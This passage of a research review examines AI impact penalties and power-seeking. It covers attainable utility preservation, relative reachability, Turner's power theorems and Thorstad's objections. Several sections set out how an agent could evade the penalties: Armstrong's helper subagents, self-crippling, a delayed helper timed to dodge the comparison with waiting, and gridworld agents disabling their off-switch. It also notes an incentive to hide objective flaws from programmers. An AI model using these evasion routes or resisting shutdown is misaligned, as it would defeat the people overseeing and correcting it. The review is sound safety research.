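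A flaw in an impact penalty might not show up in training. An agent with a crude model of the world sees few links between its actions and distant events, so its penalty seems to work. It may later learn enough physics to see that everything it does affects everything else, and then the penalty no longer restrains it. By then the agent may be too capable for anyone to switch off.

Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, changes their mind, and Alice wins instead of Bob. They want this to count as low impact, because many small events could have swung such an election, so they count only differences that the AI could have predicted. *Low impact* discusses whether such a rule would let an AI release poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt. The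 answer depends on which variables the measure includes. The AI may be unable to predict any one person's illness but still predict a rise in hospital admissions, so a measure that includes admissions would count the poisoning as an impact. Even so, the rule gives a maximizer a reason to act through processes that it can't predict.

A penalty can also be too sensitive. Yudkowsky once saw a proposed penalty on a whiteboard that was a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes. An agent with that penalty would have put all its effort into reducing tiny probabilities of huge penalties. Turner and colleagues also divide their penalty by a scaling term, which stays above zero when all auxiliary rewards are positive but can be small. If an agent could achieve only 0.01 by waiting and an action raises this to 1, the scaled penalty is 0.99/0.01 = 99.

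### Preventing the effects people want

A measure that compares the whole world with one in which the agent did nothing also counts the task's benefits as impact. *Low impact* describes an AI that must cure cancer with as little impact as possible. Fewer deaths would be an impact, so the AI might kill enough people to keep the death rate constant. It might also edit its programmers' minds so that they behave as they would have if it had stayed idle. In the most extreme version, it spreads across the galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to its expected state. Taylor and colleagues give a more modest example. A system builds a house and then keeps the owner from moving in, because living there would affect the owner's career and the local economy.

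One proposal is to exempt whatever follows causally from achieving the goal. If the goal is to build a house, the owner could then live in it without adding to the penalty. But if the house later collapsed because of a bad design, that would follow from the goal too. *Low impact* gives a similar example, in which self-replicating pink nanomachines paint cars and then consume the neighbourhood. People can easily tell this apart from an owner being pleased with a pink car, but they do so by judging which effect is bad. Designers turned to impact measures because they hoped to avoid writing such judgments down.

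The stepwise baseline solves part of this problem. Cancelling an effect afterwards does not reduce the agent's penalty, so the agent has no reason to start killing people once it has released the cure. But it can still choose a way of doing the task that has fewer consequences from the start, such as building the house without a door.

*Low impact* suggests a less demanding use for the measure, in which the system lists a plan's effects from largest to smallest and its operators decide which to allow. This would work even if nobody could write a formula that separates good effects from bad ones, but the measure would still have to detect every large effect.

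### The backup agent

Suppose two agents have to paint a hundred cars pink, and each will take over the whole job if the other stops. Each paints fifty. The first agent measures its impact by comparing this outcome with what would have happened if it had done nothing. The second agent would have painted all the cars, so the first measures its impact as roughly zero. The second agent gets the same result for itself, although together they have painted a hundred cars.

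*Low impact* credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing this problem and adds that a single agent might create it on purpose. The agent could build a backup during one task and then have almost no measured impact in the next. Designers could compare the actual world with one in which both agents did nothing, but they would first have to know which machines to count as part of the agent.

### Turner's reply

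Alexander Turner, the lead developer of attainable utility preservation, accepts much of this criticism of earlier measures and compares them to tripwires. Their designers hope that an agent can't have a large effect on people without setting one off. But the agent is still trying to gain power over people, and will avoid the tripwires if it can. It isn't clear how anyone could know that the tripwires would catch every catastrophic plan. Turner thinks that even an agent that changed the physical world as little as possible would probably cause a catastrophe, since an act like stealing a password moves very few atoms.

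Turner's alternative is to penalize the agent for changes in its own power. He conjectures that agents with bad goals tend to cause catastrophes because they seek power. If gaining power no longer benefits such an agent, it has no motive to get around the restrictions. He imagines that a paperclip-making agent of this kind would make narrow improvements in the efficiency of its production, rather than build many factories, copy itself or sit idle.

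Such an agent would examine its own abilities instead of the outside world, which would remove several of the older difficulties. A rearrangement of stars it can never reach would not change its power. It could ignore the possibility that turning left in a maze will cause a tornado, and it would not matter whether it thought of the world as atoms or quantum fields. Turner calls this a solution in concept, but admits that he has not fully turned the concept into a working formula.

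That gap is a serious weakness in the reply. Under any actual formula, power is still useful for the task, and the agent gives it up only because the penalty for measured power outweighs the benefit. If a plan brings real power without raising measured power, the agent has as much reason to choose it as it would without the penalty, so the measure becomes another tripwire that deters only the plans that trigger it.

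### A powerful helper

Armstrong found plans of this kind. His 2020 forum post *Appendix* describes a robot in a long corridor that earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button at the far end. Devices in alcoves along the corridor give a robot the permanent ability to teleport anywhere, which represents becoming very powerful. To discourage this, the designers choose one auxiliary goal, standing on a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting.

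The robot's measured ability to achieve the auxiliary goal depends on its distance from a device. From k moves away, it needs k moves to reach the device and one to teleport, so its attainable value is γ to the power k + 1. With γ = 0.9, this is 0.729 from two moves away and 0.81 from one. Stepping closer raises the value by 0.081, which is penalized. If the penalty is strong enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest device, and reaches the blue button without gaining any power.

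Suppose spare parts are within reach. The robot builds a second robot, or subagent, and stays two moves from a device throughout. Its own quickest way to the red button is still to walk to the device, so its attainable value remains 0.729. Once the subagent is running, the first robot does nothing, which incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline. The subagent walks to the device, learns to teleport and goes straight to the blue button.

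Turner asked how the first robot gets any reward from this. Armstrong answered that if the first robot must be at the button to get the reward, the helper can cripple it and carry it there.

The trick works because the penalty depends on what the first robot could achieve if it started pursuing an auxiliary goal. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a longer post from the same year, Armstrong gives the helper a conditional instruction. If the first robot ever pursues the auxiliary goal, the helper must assist or obstruct it just enough to keep the first robot's result unchanged. Otherwise the helper can do as it likes. The first robot never pursues the auxiliary goal, so the instruction affects the penalty calculation without ever restraining the helper.

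An agent doesn't need a helper if it can restrict its own future choices. Armstrong gives the example of a robot that is penalized for being close to a red button. The robot can avoid the penalty by disabling its own steering and walking straight past, since it can no longer turn and press the button.

### Attempts to close the loophole

In comments on Armstrong's post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna argued that inaction rollouts would catch many helpers, because the simulated future includes whatever the helper does. The teleporting helper escapes because the auxiliary goal counts only the first robot's presses of the red button and the helper never goes to the button. Designers could count presses by any robot and choose auxiliary goals so that any helper would achieve at least one.

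Armstrong replied that the penalty for building a helper must be larger than the penalty for doing the task safely, and a clever helper could keep the first penalty very small. He also pointed out that rollouts change what the penalty forbids. Once the helper exists, the comparison works like an inaction baseline that starts at that moment. The helper must not press the red button, but it may still acquire the power to teleport.

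A second gridworld in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows that an inaction baseline doesn't close the loophole. The agent starts eight moves from a red button and incurs a penalty whenever it gets closer. To avoid the penalty, it must take a 28-move detour to its goal, while a helper can go directly in nine moves. With γ = 0.99 and ten moves to build the helper, the direct route is worth 0.99¹⁹, about 0.83, and the detour 0.99²⁸, about 0.75. Building a helper is the better plan if it takes fewer than 19 moves.

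Under the inaction baseline, an agent can't use helpers to evade a penalty on losses. If the robot gives its only pair of legs to an independent helper, it can no longer reach the red button and incurs a penalty, unless the helper obeys its orders. Armstrong therefore thinks his objection undermines the purpose of attainable utility preservation, which is to limit the agent's power, much more than that of relative reachability.

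With an inaction baseline, measures that track the state of the world, such as the millions or billions of variables proposed by Armstrong and Levinstein, are not vulnerable to helpers because they count a change whoever causes it. But tracking the state of the world also gives an agent reason to hold the death rate constant or control the weather. Turner's measure avoids those problems by tracking only the agent's own abilities, so it misses any helper that does not change them.

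Commenting on *Appendix*, Turner called this the main open challenge in impact measurement, but thought it was a design flaw that researchers should be able to fix. He later proposed using the agent's own task reward as the only auxiliary goal. A helper that kept the agent's measured ability low would then also limit the penalized reward the agent could get, because that reward never exceeds the task reward.

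Armstrong found a way around this version too. The penalty compares continuing to build the helper with pausing for one turn. The agent can program the helper to waste its first turn if finished on time, and to start work immediately if finished a turn late. Continuing and pausing then have the same expected value, so no step in building the helper incurs a penalty. Turner largely accepted the point, but still expected a better design to solve the problem.

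Armstrong worked out these examples by hand, mostly with a single auxiliary goal. A large set of goals would place many more conditions on the helper, and he has no general proof that an agent could build one that meets them all. He argues that a very capable agent probably could, since a person has already done it in simple cases and the agent only needs a lower penalty than its alternatives have. The examples show that these formulas do not remove the motive to gain power, but not how capable an agent would have to be to exploit them.

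### What a milder agent would still get wrong

Some of these failures would remain if a quantilizer chose among plans by the same penalized score. In Sushi, the agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so it took the dish in roughly one run out of five. Suppose the quantilizer's base distribution also gives taking the dish a 20 per cent chance. The starting-state baseline ranks taking the dish above leaving it, so a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would take it 40 per cent of the time, and one with q = 0.2 would take it every time. Quantilizing gives little protection here because taking a dish off a belt is an ordinary action, so designers have to correct the baseline itself.

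The two agents painting a hundred cars do not need to search for anything unusual either, because sharing the work is enough to bring their measured impact to zero. Mildness also would not repair a penalty that chaotic effects have saturated, since such a penalty no longer distinguishes one plan from another. A quantilizer's safety would then depend only on its base distribution and its value of q.

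If one human plan in a billion involved anything like spreading across galaxies to hold the stars in place, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose such a plan at most one time in 100 million, however small its measured impact. The extreme versions of hiding and freezing the world therefore come mainly from maximization. Offsetting in Vase requires both a flawed baseline and maximization. The baseline rewards the agent for putting the vase back, but people who have just rescued a vase rarely do that, so a mild agent would rarely do it either.

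Helpers fall between these cases. Few people would design a helper whose instructions exactly cancel a penalty, so a quantilizer would seldom do so. But people often delegate work to assistants and machines, and a mild agent might do the same without trying to evade the penalty. If the helper then became powerful without changing the agent's own abilities, attainable utility preservation would still not penalize the helper's gain in power.

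A better baseline can correct only the faults that someone has thought of. Krakovna and colleagues say there may be bad incentives they have not considered, and their gridworlds test for ones they already knew about. To test how a method handles the maximizer's search for flaws, Taylor and colleagues proposed using video games with bugs that a clever sequence of moves can exploit. A method would pass if its agent got a high score without using the bugs.

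## Power-seeking as the target of the penalty

Turner wants to penalize the agent for gaining power. Of the two main measures, only attainable utility preservation can do this, because it counts gains as well as losses. Relative reachability counts only lost options, so an agent that takes over a factory, a fortune or its own off-switch incurs no penalty as long as it closes off no options in the process.

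### The off-switch test

Turner and colleagues compared the measures in the Correction gridworld, where an agent passes if it leaves its off-switch alone.

| Agent | Changes that count | Point of comparison | Leaves the switch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation (AUP) | Gains and losses | Doing nothing from this step on | Yes |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Gains and losses | Never having acted | Yes |
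| AUP, losses only | Losses | Doing nothing from this step on | No |
| Relative reachability | Losses | Never having acted | No |
| AUP without a model | Gains and losses | Doing nothing for one step | No |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Gains and losses | The starting state | No |

The first and third agents differ only in whether gains count, so this difference must explain why one passes and the other fails. By default, the agent will soon shut down and be unable to achieve anything. Disabling the switch improves its prospects for every auxiliary goal, so a penalty that counts only losses is zero. Relative reachability fails for the same reason, while AUP with the same inaction baseline passes. This second comparison is weaker evidence because the two agents also had different auxiliary goals and penalty strengths. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference between the two kinds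 of penalty in their own tests with the inaction baseline.

Counting gains is not enough if the agent looks only one step ahead. Suppose the single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996. Turner and colleagues calculate that disabling its off-switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250, while waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. The penalty is the difference, 1, and after scaling and multiplying by λ = 0.67 the deduction is less than 0.003. If the agent compared disabling the switch with being off, the penalty would be 250.

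Turner, writing as TurnTrout, first proposed the method in a 2018 forum post, and Krakovna questioned in a comment whether the penalty should count gains. The switch in such a gridworld might be a supervisor's signal, which the agent should respect, or an obstacle, which it should remove. The agent cannot tell which from the environment, and a penalty on gains discourages it from touching the switch either way. Krakovna feared that the agent would settle for worse solutions than it needed to for safety.

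Another reader of the post asked whether the agent would receive a larger penalty for seizing control or for letting people confine it to a box. Turner answered that seizing control would bring the larger penalty, because the penalty measures change from what happens by default, which here is confinement. The penalty therefore limits changes in an agent's power but not how much power it has. If nobody plans to remove an agent that already runs a power station, keeping control incurs no penalty, while handing the station over is penalized as a loss of power.

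### From no gain in power to no catastrophe

This target is based on Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture. The conjecture is that goals that differ from what people want tend to make catastrophic plans optimal because power is useful for pursuing those goals. Turner calls an event a catastrophe for someone if it destroys their ability to get what they want. It is an objective catastrophe if it does this to many different kinds of agent, as an asteroid strike would to both people and trout.

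Turner limits the conjecture to agents that optimize a reward function in the real world or another complex environment with other agents, so it doesn't cover a perfect noughts-and-crosses player. He considers one AI at a time and sets aside the wider effects of many groups deploying such systems. He also grants exceptions. A goal best served by doing nothing is wrong but harmless. A goal that values hurting people leads to catastrophe even if the AI doesn't seek power. An AI might also start a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid.

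Turner supports the conjecture with two claims. The first is that people who still control their future can get most of what they want in the long run. Human values may be intricate and easy to get wrong, but the ability to pursue them is more robust, because people with energy, time and competence can rebuild after most losses. The second claim is that an agent has no realistic reason to take control from people except to use it for its own goal. Krakovna was not convinced, since a pandemic or an accidental nuclear war can happen without anyone taking over the world.

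Even if true, the conjecture does not directly imply that a penalty on gains in power would prevent catastrophes. One reader pointed out that people teleported to the moon would tend to die from lack of oxygen, but giving them oxygen alone would not save them. Similarly, an agent that no longer benefits from power might still have another reason to choose a catastrophic plan. Turner needs the stronger claim that the catastrophe would not happen if the agent did not benefit from power.

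The argument for the penalty also depends on measuring power correctly, and a helper can gain power without changing the agent's measured abilities. Moreover, the penalty covers the agent's power, while a catastrophe is defined in terms of people's power. Turner connects the two through competition: if two agents each want as much power as possible, each gains by taking resources from the other, even though their reward functions have the same form. This gives some reason to expect that an agent that gains a great deal of power will take it from people. But the argument for the penalty requires the converse, that an agent that takes power from people also gains power itself, and an agent can burn down a forest without being any better off. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, acknowledge that they do not yet understand formally whether, when or why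 agents that seek power take it from others.

A penalty that worked would also restrict an agent with good goals. Turner accepts that people could not ask a penalized agent to keep the whole future safe alone, since that would take a lot of power. He still expects useful work from it, because its reward carries some information about what people want, and people can switch it off if they dislike its behavior.

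### Power as average ability

To test ideas like these mathematically, Turner and Smith's group define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do on average across many goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from state s onwards if it pursues the goal R, and E averages over goals drawn from some distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control which state it is already in. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average reward per step.

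Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently off gets the off state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there will choose the better one, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. With n states to choose from, the power is n/(n + 1), which is 0.9 for nine states and 0.99 for ninety-nine. Most of the increase comes from the first few options.

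AUP with random auxiliary goals takes a small sample from such a distribution, but it adds up the size of the change in the agent's ability at each goal instead of measuring the change in average ability. If an action makes the agent better at one goal by 3 and worse at another by 3, the agent's average ability stays the same, but the penalty counts a change of 6. For a given set of goals, the average penalty is therefore always at least as large as the change in average ability. The method penalizes every gain in power that shows up in the sample, along with many changes that bring no power, such as breaking a vase.

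### Why most goals favour power

Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments the optimal policy for most reward functions seeks power in this sense. A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), gives a simple example from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best outcome in only two of the six possible orders, so the best policy stays alive in the other four.

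The general theorem compares two actions. It assumes that everything the agent could do after the second action has a counterpart among the things it could do after the first, and that the agent can reach the states involved only through these actions. Under these assumptions, for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among states make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. A further result is that agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future tend not to end up in any one particular resting state. Shutdown is usually such a state, so they tend to avoid it.

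Turner and colleagues also use the theorem to suggest that optimal policies tend not to smash a vase immediately, since a broken vase leaves fewer options. So the value of keeping options open can give an agent a reason both to protect the vase and to disable its off-switch. Relative reachability rewards this kind of caution, which helps explain why it does nothing to discourage power-seeking.

The proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Even in these environments, gaining power sometimes requires a detour that is not worth taking under most reward functions. The authors conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. "Most reward functions" means most rearrangements of a given reward function, counted equally, and the authors note that some may be more likely than others in practice.

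### Whether the theorems predict anything

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, considers this equal counting a serious flaw. Even minimally competent designers do not assign rewards at random, so a theorem that assumes nothing about designers describes what happens when nobody applies judgement. In his 2026 paper, Thorstad imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean the person narrowly avoided becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more bad rearrangements without making any of them more likely.

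This is a good objection to reading the theorem as a forecast. But the case for a penalty requires only the weaker claim that designers who get a reward wrong have no special reason to expect the mistake to make power useless. The theorem gives some support for that claim, though real mistakes in a reward are not random shuffles either.

Thorstad also argues that the theorem proves the wrong thing. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve goals, which might be drinking green tea or saving the whales. An argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity has to show that many agents would seek enough power to do so, and staying switched on takes far less power than that. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might even reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

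In his most inventive objection, Dreamland, designers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of connected states that the agent can enter but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so the designers would have solved the shutdown problem with a trick. If defenders of the theorem answer that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states alike, they give up the counting of states that made shutdown look unattractive.

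Dreamland is also a problem for any power penalty that uses random goals. If every sheep-counting state gets its own random reward, an agent in Dreamland can achieve nearly any auxiliary goal, so its measured power rises enormously. Attainable utility preservation would then penalize the agent for retiring there instead of shutting down. A measure of power therefore depends on how designers divide the world into states, and using random goals doesn't correct a bad division.

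Thorstad's remaining objection is that such models describe an agent capable enough to overcome all human resistance but too crude to understand, or care about, the reasons against doing so. Like his bank robbery example, this is a reason to doubt that anyone will build such agents, but it doesn't show that a pure reward maximizer would need no penalty.

### Whether milder choice removes the tendency

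The 2019 theorem is about optimal agents, but Turner and Tadepalli proved that an agent that optimizes less does not necessarily seek less power. Their theorem depends on whether the agent is retargetable, meaning that changing its goal can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another. For a retargetable agent, if one set contains n copies of the other, at least n times as many rearrangements of the goal favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

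They proved this for agents that maximize or minimize utility. It also holds for Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose better outcomes with exponentially higher probability, and for agents that draw k options at random and take the best. The same is true for satisficers and for quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. More generally, the theorem applies to any rule that chooses using only the options' expected utilities. It does not apply to an agent that always takes the same action, whatever its goal.

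The Pac-Man example shows why. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in the two orders where death is worth 0. In the other four, death and one fruit both pass the threshold, so it survives half the time. Across all six orders it survives two-thirds of the time on average. The maximizer, which survives in four of the six orders, has the same average, and so does an agent that picks any outcome at random. Milder optimization spreads survival more evenly over the possible goals without making it rarer.

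A quantilizer can do better if its base distribution is not uniform. If the distribution comes from trusted people who hardly ever attempt a takeover, the 1/q bound keeps takeovers rare whatever the quantilizer's goal. The KL penalty also depends on its base policy, since a uniform one produces the Boltzmann rule that the theorem covers. In both cases the protection against power-seeking comes from the trusted distribution, and choosing less sharply would not be enough on its own.

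An impact penalty can reduce the tendency to seek power in a way that mild choice alone cannot, because it lowers the value of certain outcomes whatever the goal is. Suppose death is Pac-Man's default outcome and the designers deduct 6 from the value of surviving to reach either fruit. If death is worth 5, the better fruit is now worth only 10 − 6 = 4, so a maximizer chooses death. With this deduction, a maximizer survives in only two of the six possible orderings of the values, and with a deduction above 10 it never survives.

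With that larger deduction, however, none of these goals will make Pac-Man fetch a fruit. Turner and Tadepalli observe that a useful general agent is retargetable, meaning that people can direct it to many different tasks, and they expect better training methods to make agents more retargetable. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early learning algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room, so no change of reward can send it elsewhere, while algorithms that explore better can be redirected to many more outcomes. A power penalty therefore has to block the outcomes that need dangerous power and leave the agent free to pursue the rest.

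### Penalizing the agent for its own success

It is difficult to choose auxiliary goals that detect every dangerous gain in power. In his original post, TurnTrout allowed for all computable goals and argued that if an action changes the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, it must also change the agent's ability to achieve at least one other. A reader found the proof unclear. In practice, a program can track only a few goals, and these may not include one that detects the gain.

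Turner later considered a single auxiliary goal, staying switched on, which he thought a fairly good stand-in for power. But a helper like Armstrong's could hold the agent's measured ability to survive constant while its ability to do its real task grew. Since an agent normally wants power in order to do its own task better, Turner proposed to use the task reward R as the auxiliary goal:

penalty = λ · | Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅) | / Q(s, ∅)

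He then changed this formula in three ways. Q(s, a) includes the reward the agent gets immediately, so the formula penalizes it for doing its job as well as for becoming more powerful. Turner therefore compared only the value of the states that follow. He also dropped the penalty for losses, because a cautious agent often has to pass up chances to do better. Finally, he replaced the denominator. As an agent approaches the most it could ever achieve, further gains look small even if they require taking power from people, and dividing by a large Q-value makes them look smaller still. The new denominator is what the agent loses by waiting for one step:

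penalty = λ · max( V′(a) − V′(∅), 0 ) / ( V*(s) − Q(s, ∅) )

V′(a) is the expected task value of the state that follows action a, assuming the agent then acts as well as it can. If the agent loses nothing by waiting, it waits.

Suppose the painting agent needs three more actions to finish the car, receives a reward of 1 for the last one, and has γ = 0.99. Its first action raises the value of the next state from 0.9801 to 0.99, a gain of 0.0099. Dividing this gain by the 0.0098 the agent would lose by waiting gives a penalty of 1.01λ. The second action incurs the same penalty, and the third incurs none because no reward remains once the car is finished. The job's total value is about 0.98 − 2.01λ, so the agent does it only if λ is below about 0.49. For a job of ten actions, the limit is about 0.10. The agent is penalized for ordinary progress towards finishing a car, even though it gains no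 power over people.

If the same agent could also take over every paint shop in the country and earn far more, it would give up much more by waiting, and a modest step towards one car would incur only a small penalty. The formula thus measures how close each action comes to the best available way of pursuing the task. This makes it closer to a penalty on optimization itself than other impact measures are, although the agent still chooses the plan with the highest penalized score.

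An agent can maximize a function that penalizes its ability to maximize without contradiction, because two different functions are involved. The agent maximizes the penalized reward, while the penalty applies to its ability to earn the unpenalized reward R, which is an upper bound on the penalized reward.

This ceiling does little to restrain a very capable agent. Turner himself thinks that locking a superintelligence in a box would hardly reduce what it could eventually achieve. Its ability to earn R would then start near the maximum, so the penalized reward could still rise a lot. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, noted that the agent can also collect as much immediate reward as it likes, so the method is safe only if greedily pursuing R one step at a time is safe. Armstrong's trick with a delayed helper exploits the comparison with waiting.

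Turner tested the final formula in the Correction gridworld. The agent disabled the off-switch only when λ was 0.125 or lower, whereas the earlier agent without a model did so at any λ up to 1. He left open whether the formula would encourage mild behaviour in richer environments.

### Criticism of the own-reward version

Krakovna objected that the formula sets the task reward and the penalty directly against each other. She expected the agent either to do nothing or to simply maximize its reward, as critics had predicted in the strawberry case. The painting example partly supports her, since the agent is penalized for the progress it makes on any job that takes more than one step.

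Shah asked how an agent can optimize for something over time without becoming more able to achieve it. Apart from collecting immediate reward, nearly everything useful an agent does puts it in a better position to succeed later. Turner replied by distinguishing output from capacity. The paint-shop manager's staff would understand that distinction because they already have an idea of what capacity is, but the formula contains no such concept.

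Shah also doubted that the formula measures the right thing. He asked why limiting the agent's ability to achieve its own goal should preserve people's ability to achieve theirs, since a penalty is needed only because the agent's reward differs from what people want. It would if both abilities depended on how much power the agent had. But Shah did not believe this version would keep the agent's power low unless the penalty was so strong that the agent did nothing.

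Krakovna's third complaint was that the new version abandons the original purpose of impact penalties. With random auxiliary goals, designers can at least penalize lost options and so protect the vase. The new version uses the agent's own reward and counts only increases, so the agent incurs no penalty for smashing a vase that is irrelevant to its task. She also thought one gridworld was far too little testing, and suspected that a formula with so many separate repairs had more undiscovered problems.

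Turner agreed that the approach would be wildly inappropriate for a game like SafeLife, where the aim is to avoid ordinary side effects. He was concerned with superintelligent agents, which he thought might avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over them. He accepted that his equations did not work as well as he would like, but still thought a better formula could capture the idea. His defence leaves ordinary damage to human oversight, so it works only if people notice the damage and the agent has something to lose when they do.

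### Whose power to protect

Shah's question about people's abilities suggests measuring those abilities directly. Researchers had earlier studied a related quantity, empowerment, which measures how much information an agent's actions carry about its later observations. Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing an AI's own empowerment to avoid side effects. Turner and colleagues noted that the result of such a penalty depends too much on how designers encode the agent's actions.

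Other researchers have instead rewarded an AI for a human's empowerment. Turner and colleagues summarize earlier experiments in which agents that minimized another player's empowerment behaved like adversaries, while agents that maximized a human's empowerment were helpful. Jessica Taylor made the related suggestion in 2016 that designers could estimate what kinds of power an unaligned AI would try to acquire, then build an aligned one that acquires the same kinds for its user.

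An objective of this sort deals with Shah's objection more directly than a penalty on the agent's own power, since it measures the abilities that a catastrophe would destroy. But it requires the agent to identify people and work out what they can do, which loses one of the main advantages of Turner's approach, that the agent needs only its own reward function. The agent would also still be maximizing an imperfect measure. People who sign a long contract or promise to stay in one town close off options on purpose, so an agent that maximizes their options would have a reason to talk them out of such commitments.

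## What the penalty leaves wrong when the values are misspecified

An agent with a wrong reward can do harm without gaining any power. A wrong reward leads to harm in three main ways, which can occur together, and the two penalties affect each one differently.

A reward can make power useful to an agent. If the owner wants one pink car but rewards the agent for every pink car, the agent gains by taking over other paint shops. Attainable utility preservation penalizes the takeover if it changes the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals. Relative reachability does not penalize it unless it also makes some states harder to reach.

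A reward can also do little to discourage lasting damage because it leaves out something people value, such as the vase in the agent's path. Both measures penalize the agent for breaking the vase if doing so limits what the agent itself can do later.

Finally, the task itself can be harmful. Suppose the owner gives the agent the neighbour's number plate by mistake. Painting the neighbour's car uses the same paint and changes the agent's options in the same way as painting the right one, so both jobs get the same penalty. Neither measure gives the agent a reason to prefer the right car, or to ask which car the owner meant.

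### A recommender that gains no control

In 2020, Turner and colleagues listed the radicalization of users by content recommenders among the harms of misspecification they hoped to reduce. They did not test their method on a recommender, but a hypothetical one shows the difficulty.

Suppose a video service rewards its recommender for the hours people spend watching, and videos that make people anxious keep them watching slightly longer. The recommender acquires no money or computers and does nothing to avoid being switched off. Its users would feel better after a couple of evenings of other videos, but it keeps showing them the ones that make them anxious.

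A video recommender can show a harmful video for a reward of 1.2, a harmless one for a reward of 1, or nothing, which scores 0. If both videos change the recommender's own options equally, so that each gets a penalty of 0.3, then at penalty strength λ they score 1.2 − 0.3λ and 1 − 0.3λ. The harmful video scores higher at every λ, so no penalty strength makes the recommender choose the harmless one. Once λ is above 4, it shows nothing.

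Relative reachability would penalize the harmful video more if some users never recovered, because states in which they are well would be unreachable. But this works only if the recommender's description of the world includes how people feel as well as what they click on. Attainable utility preservation has a similar limitation. Turner and colleagues accept that an agent may have distant effects that do not show up in its auxiliary values.

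They also prove that their penalty is light for actions that are easy to reverse. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other in k steps, and auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, then no auxiliary value differs between the two states by more than

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.97, the value in the SafeLife experiments, and k = 2, this limit is 1.97, while an irreversible change could make a difference of up to 33. A light penalty makes sense for a crate that the agent may need to push aside and can push back. But the recommender has no reason to reverse what it does to its users, so they could be unhappy for years while it incurs only a small penalty each evening.

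A recommender that holds people's attention for longer may also become better able to influence them. Attainable utility preservation could penalize this gain in ability, but it would equally penalize a recommender that attracted the same audience by showing good videos.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has raised a similar doubt about much larger harms. He thought that as people came to depend on AI systems they did not understand, those systems were more likely to take the world off course over months or years than in one sudden catastrophe. He asked in what sense such an outcome would have more impact than the one people intended.

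### Correcting the reward in later rounds

Turner and colleagues intend the penalty to preserve the agent's ability to optimize the correct reward once the designers supply it. They do not claim that the penalty itself corrects the reward. They describe design as a repeated game in which the aim is low regret for the correct reward, where regret is the total shortfall, over all rounds, compared with an agent that had the correct reward from the start.

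Suppose the best policy would earn 1 in each of ten rounds. The agent earns nothing in the first round because its reward is wrong, and the designers then correct it. If the factory's equipment is intact, the regret is 1. If the agent broke equipment in the first round and can earn only half as much afterwards, the regret is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. A successful penalty prevents the extra 4.5 but not the original 1. In their 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues accept the loss from an agent that paces the factory floor uselessly, but not from one that destroys value for the true task.

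This account depends on designers noticing the error. If they take six rounds to notice, the regret is 6 even when the penalty works perfectly. If the wrong task also does harm worth −1 in each of those rounds, the regret is 12. The recommender's designers might never notice, because the viewing hours they track are going up. A penalty could even delay them by preventing the drastic behaviour that would have alerted them. Taylor and colleagues add that a system has an incentive to conceal a flaw in its objective if it knows that its programmers would repair the flaw.

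The designers must also still be able to correct the agent. Turner and colleagues illustrate their Correction gridworld with a factory robot that paints vases the wrong colour, and they conclude that their agents are significantly easier to correct. But in that gridworld, correction means switching the agent off, which stops it from achieving any auxiliary goal. Designers might instead replace the reward while the agent is running. The agent calculates each auxiliary value as if it pursued that goal from then on, so blocking the replacement might leave every value unchanged and incur no penalty.

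Finally, the harm has to be reversible. Correcting the reward cannot give users back the years they spent anxious or revive a worker the robot killed. The penalty may also come too late to prevent some harm. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent can still make serious mistakes during training.

Their experiments mostly tested rewards that left something out. In SafeLife, the reward covered grey or red cells and ignored the green cells the designers wanted to protect. The experimenters always counted a completed task in the agent's favour, so they did not test what a penalty does when the task is harmful.

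### What λ can express

The suggestion that λ expresses how much designers distrust the reward works better for omissions than for harmful tasks. The more a designer thinks the reward may have left out, the more sense it makes for the agent to avoid disturbing things in general. But designers can't use a single number to specify which part of the reward they distrust. A designer who suspects that viewing hours are a poor guide to wellbeing wants the recommender to treat that part of its reward as uncertain. Raising λ makes the recommender less likely to do anything at all, but the harmful video still ranks above the harmless one.

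In the original method, λ also stays the same whatever the agent or its designers learn. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, note that the method offers no principled way to choose λ. They propose raising it after observed harm and lowering it after safe actions, which would help only with harm that somebody recognizes.

### Agents that doubt their own objective

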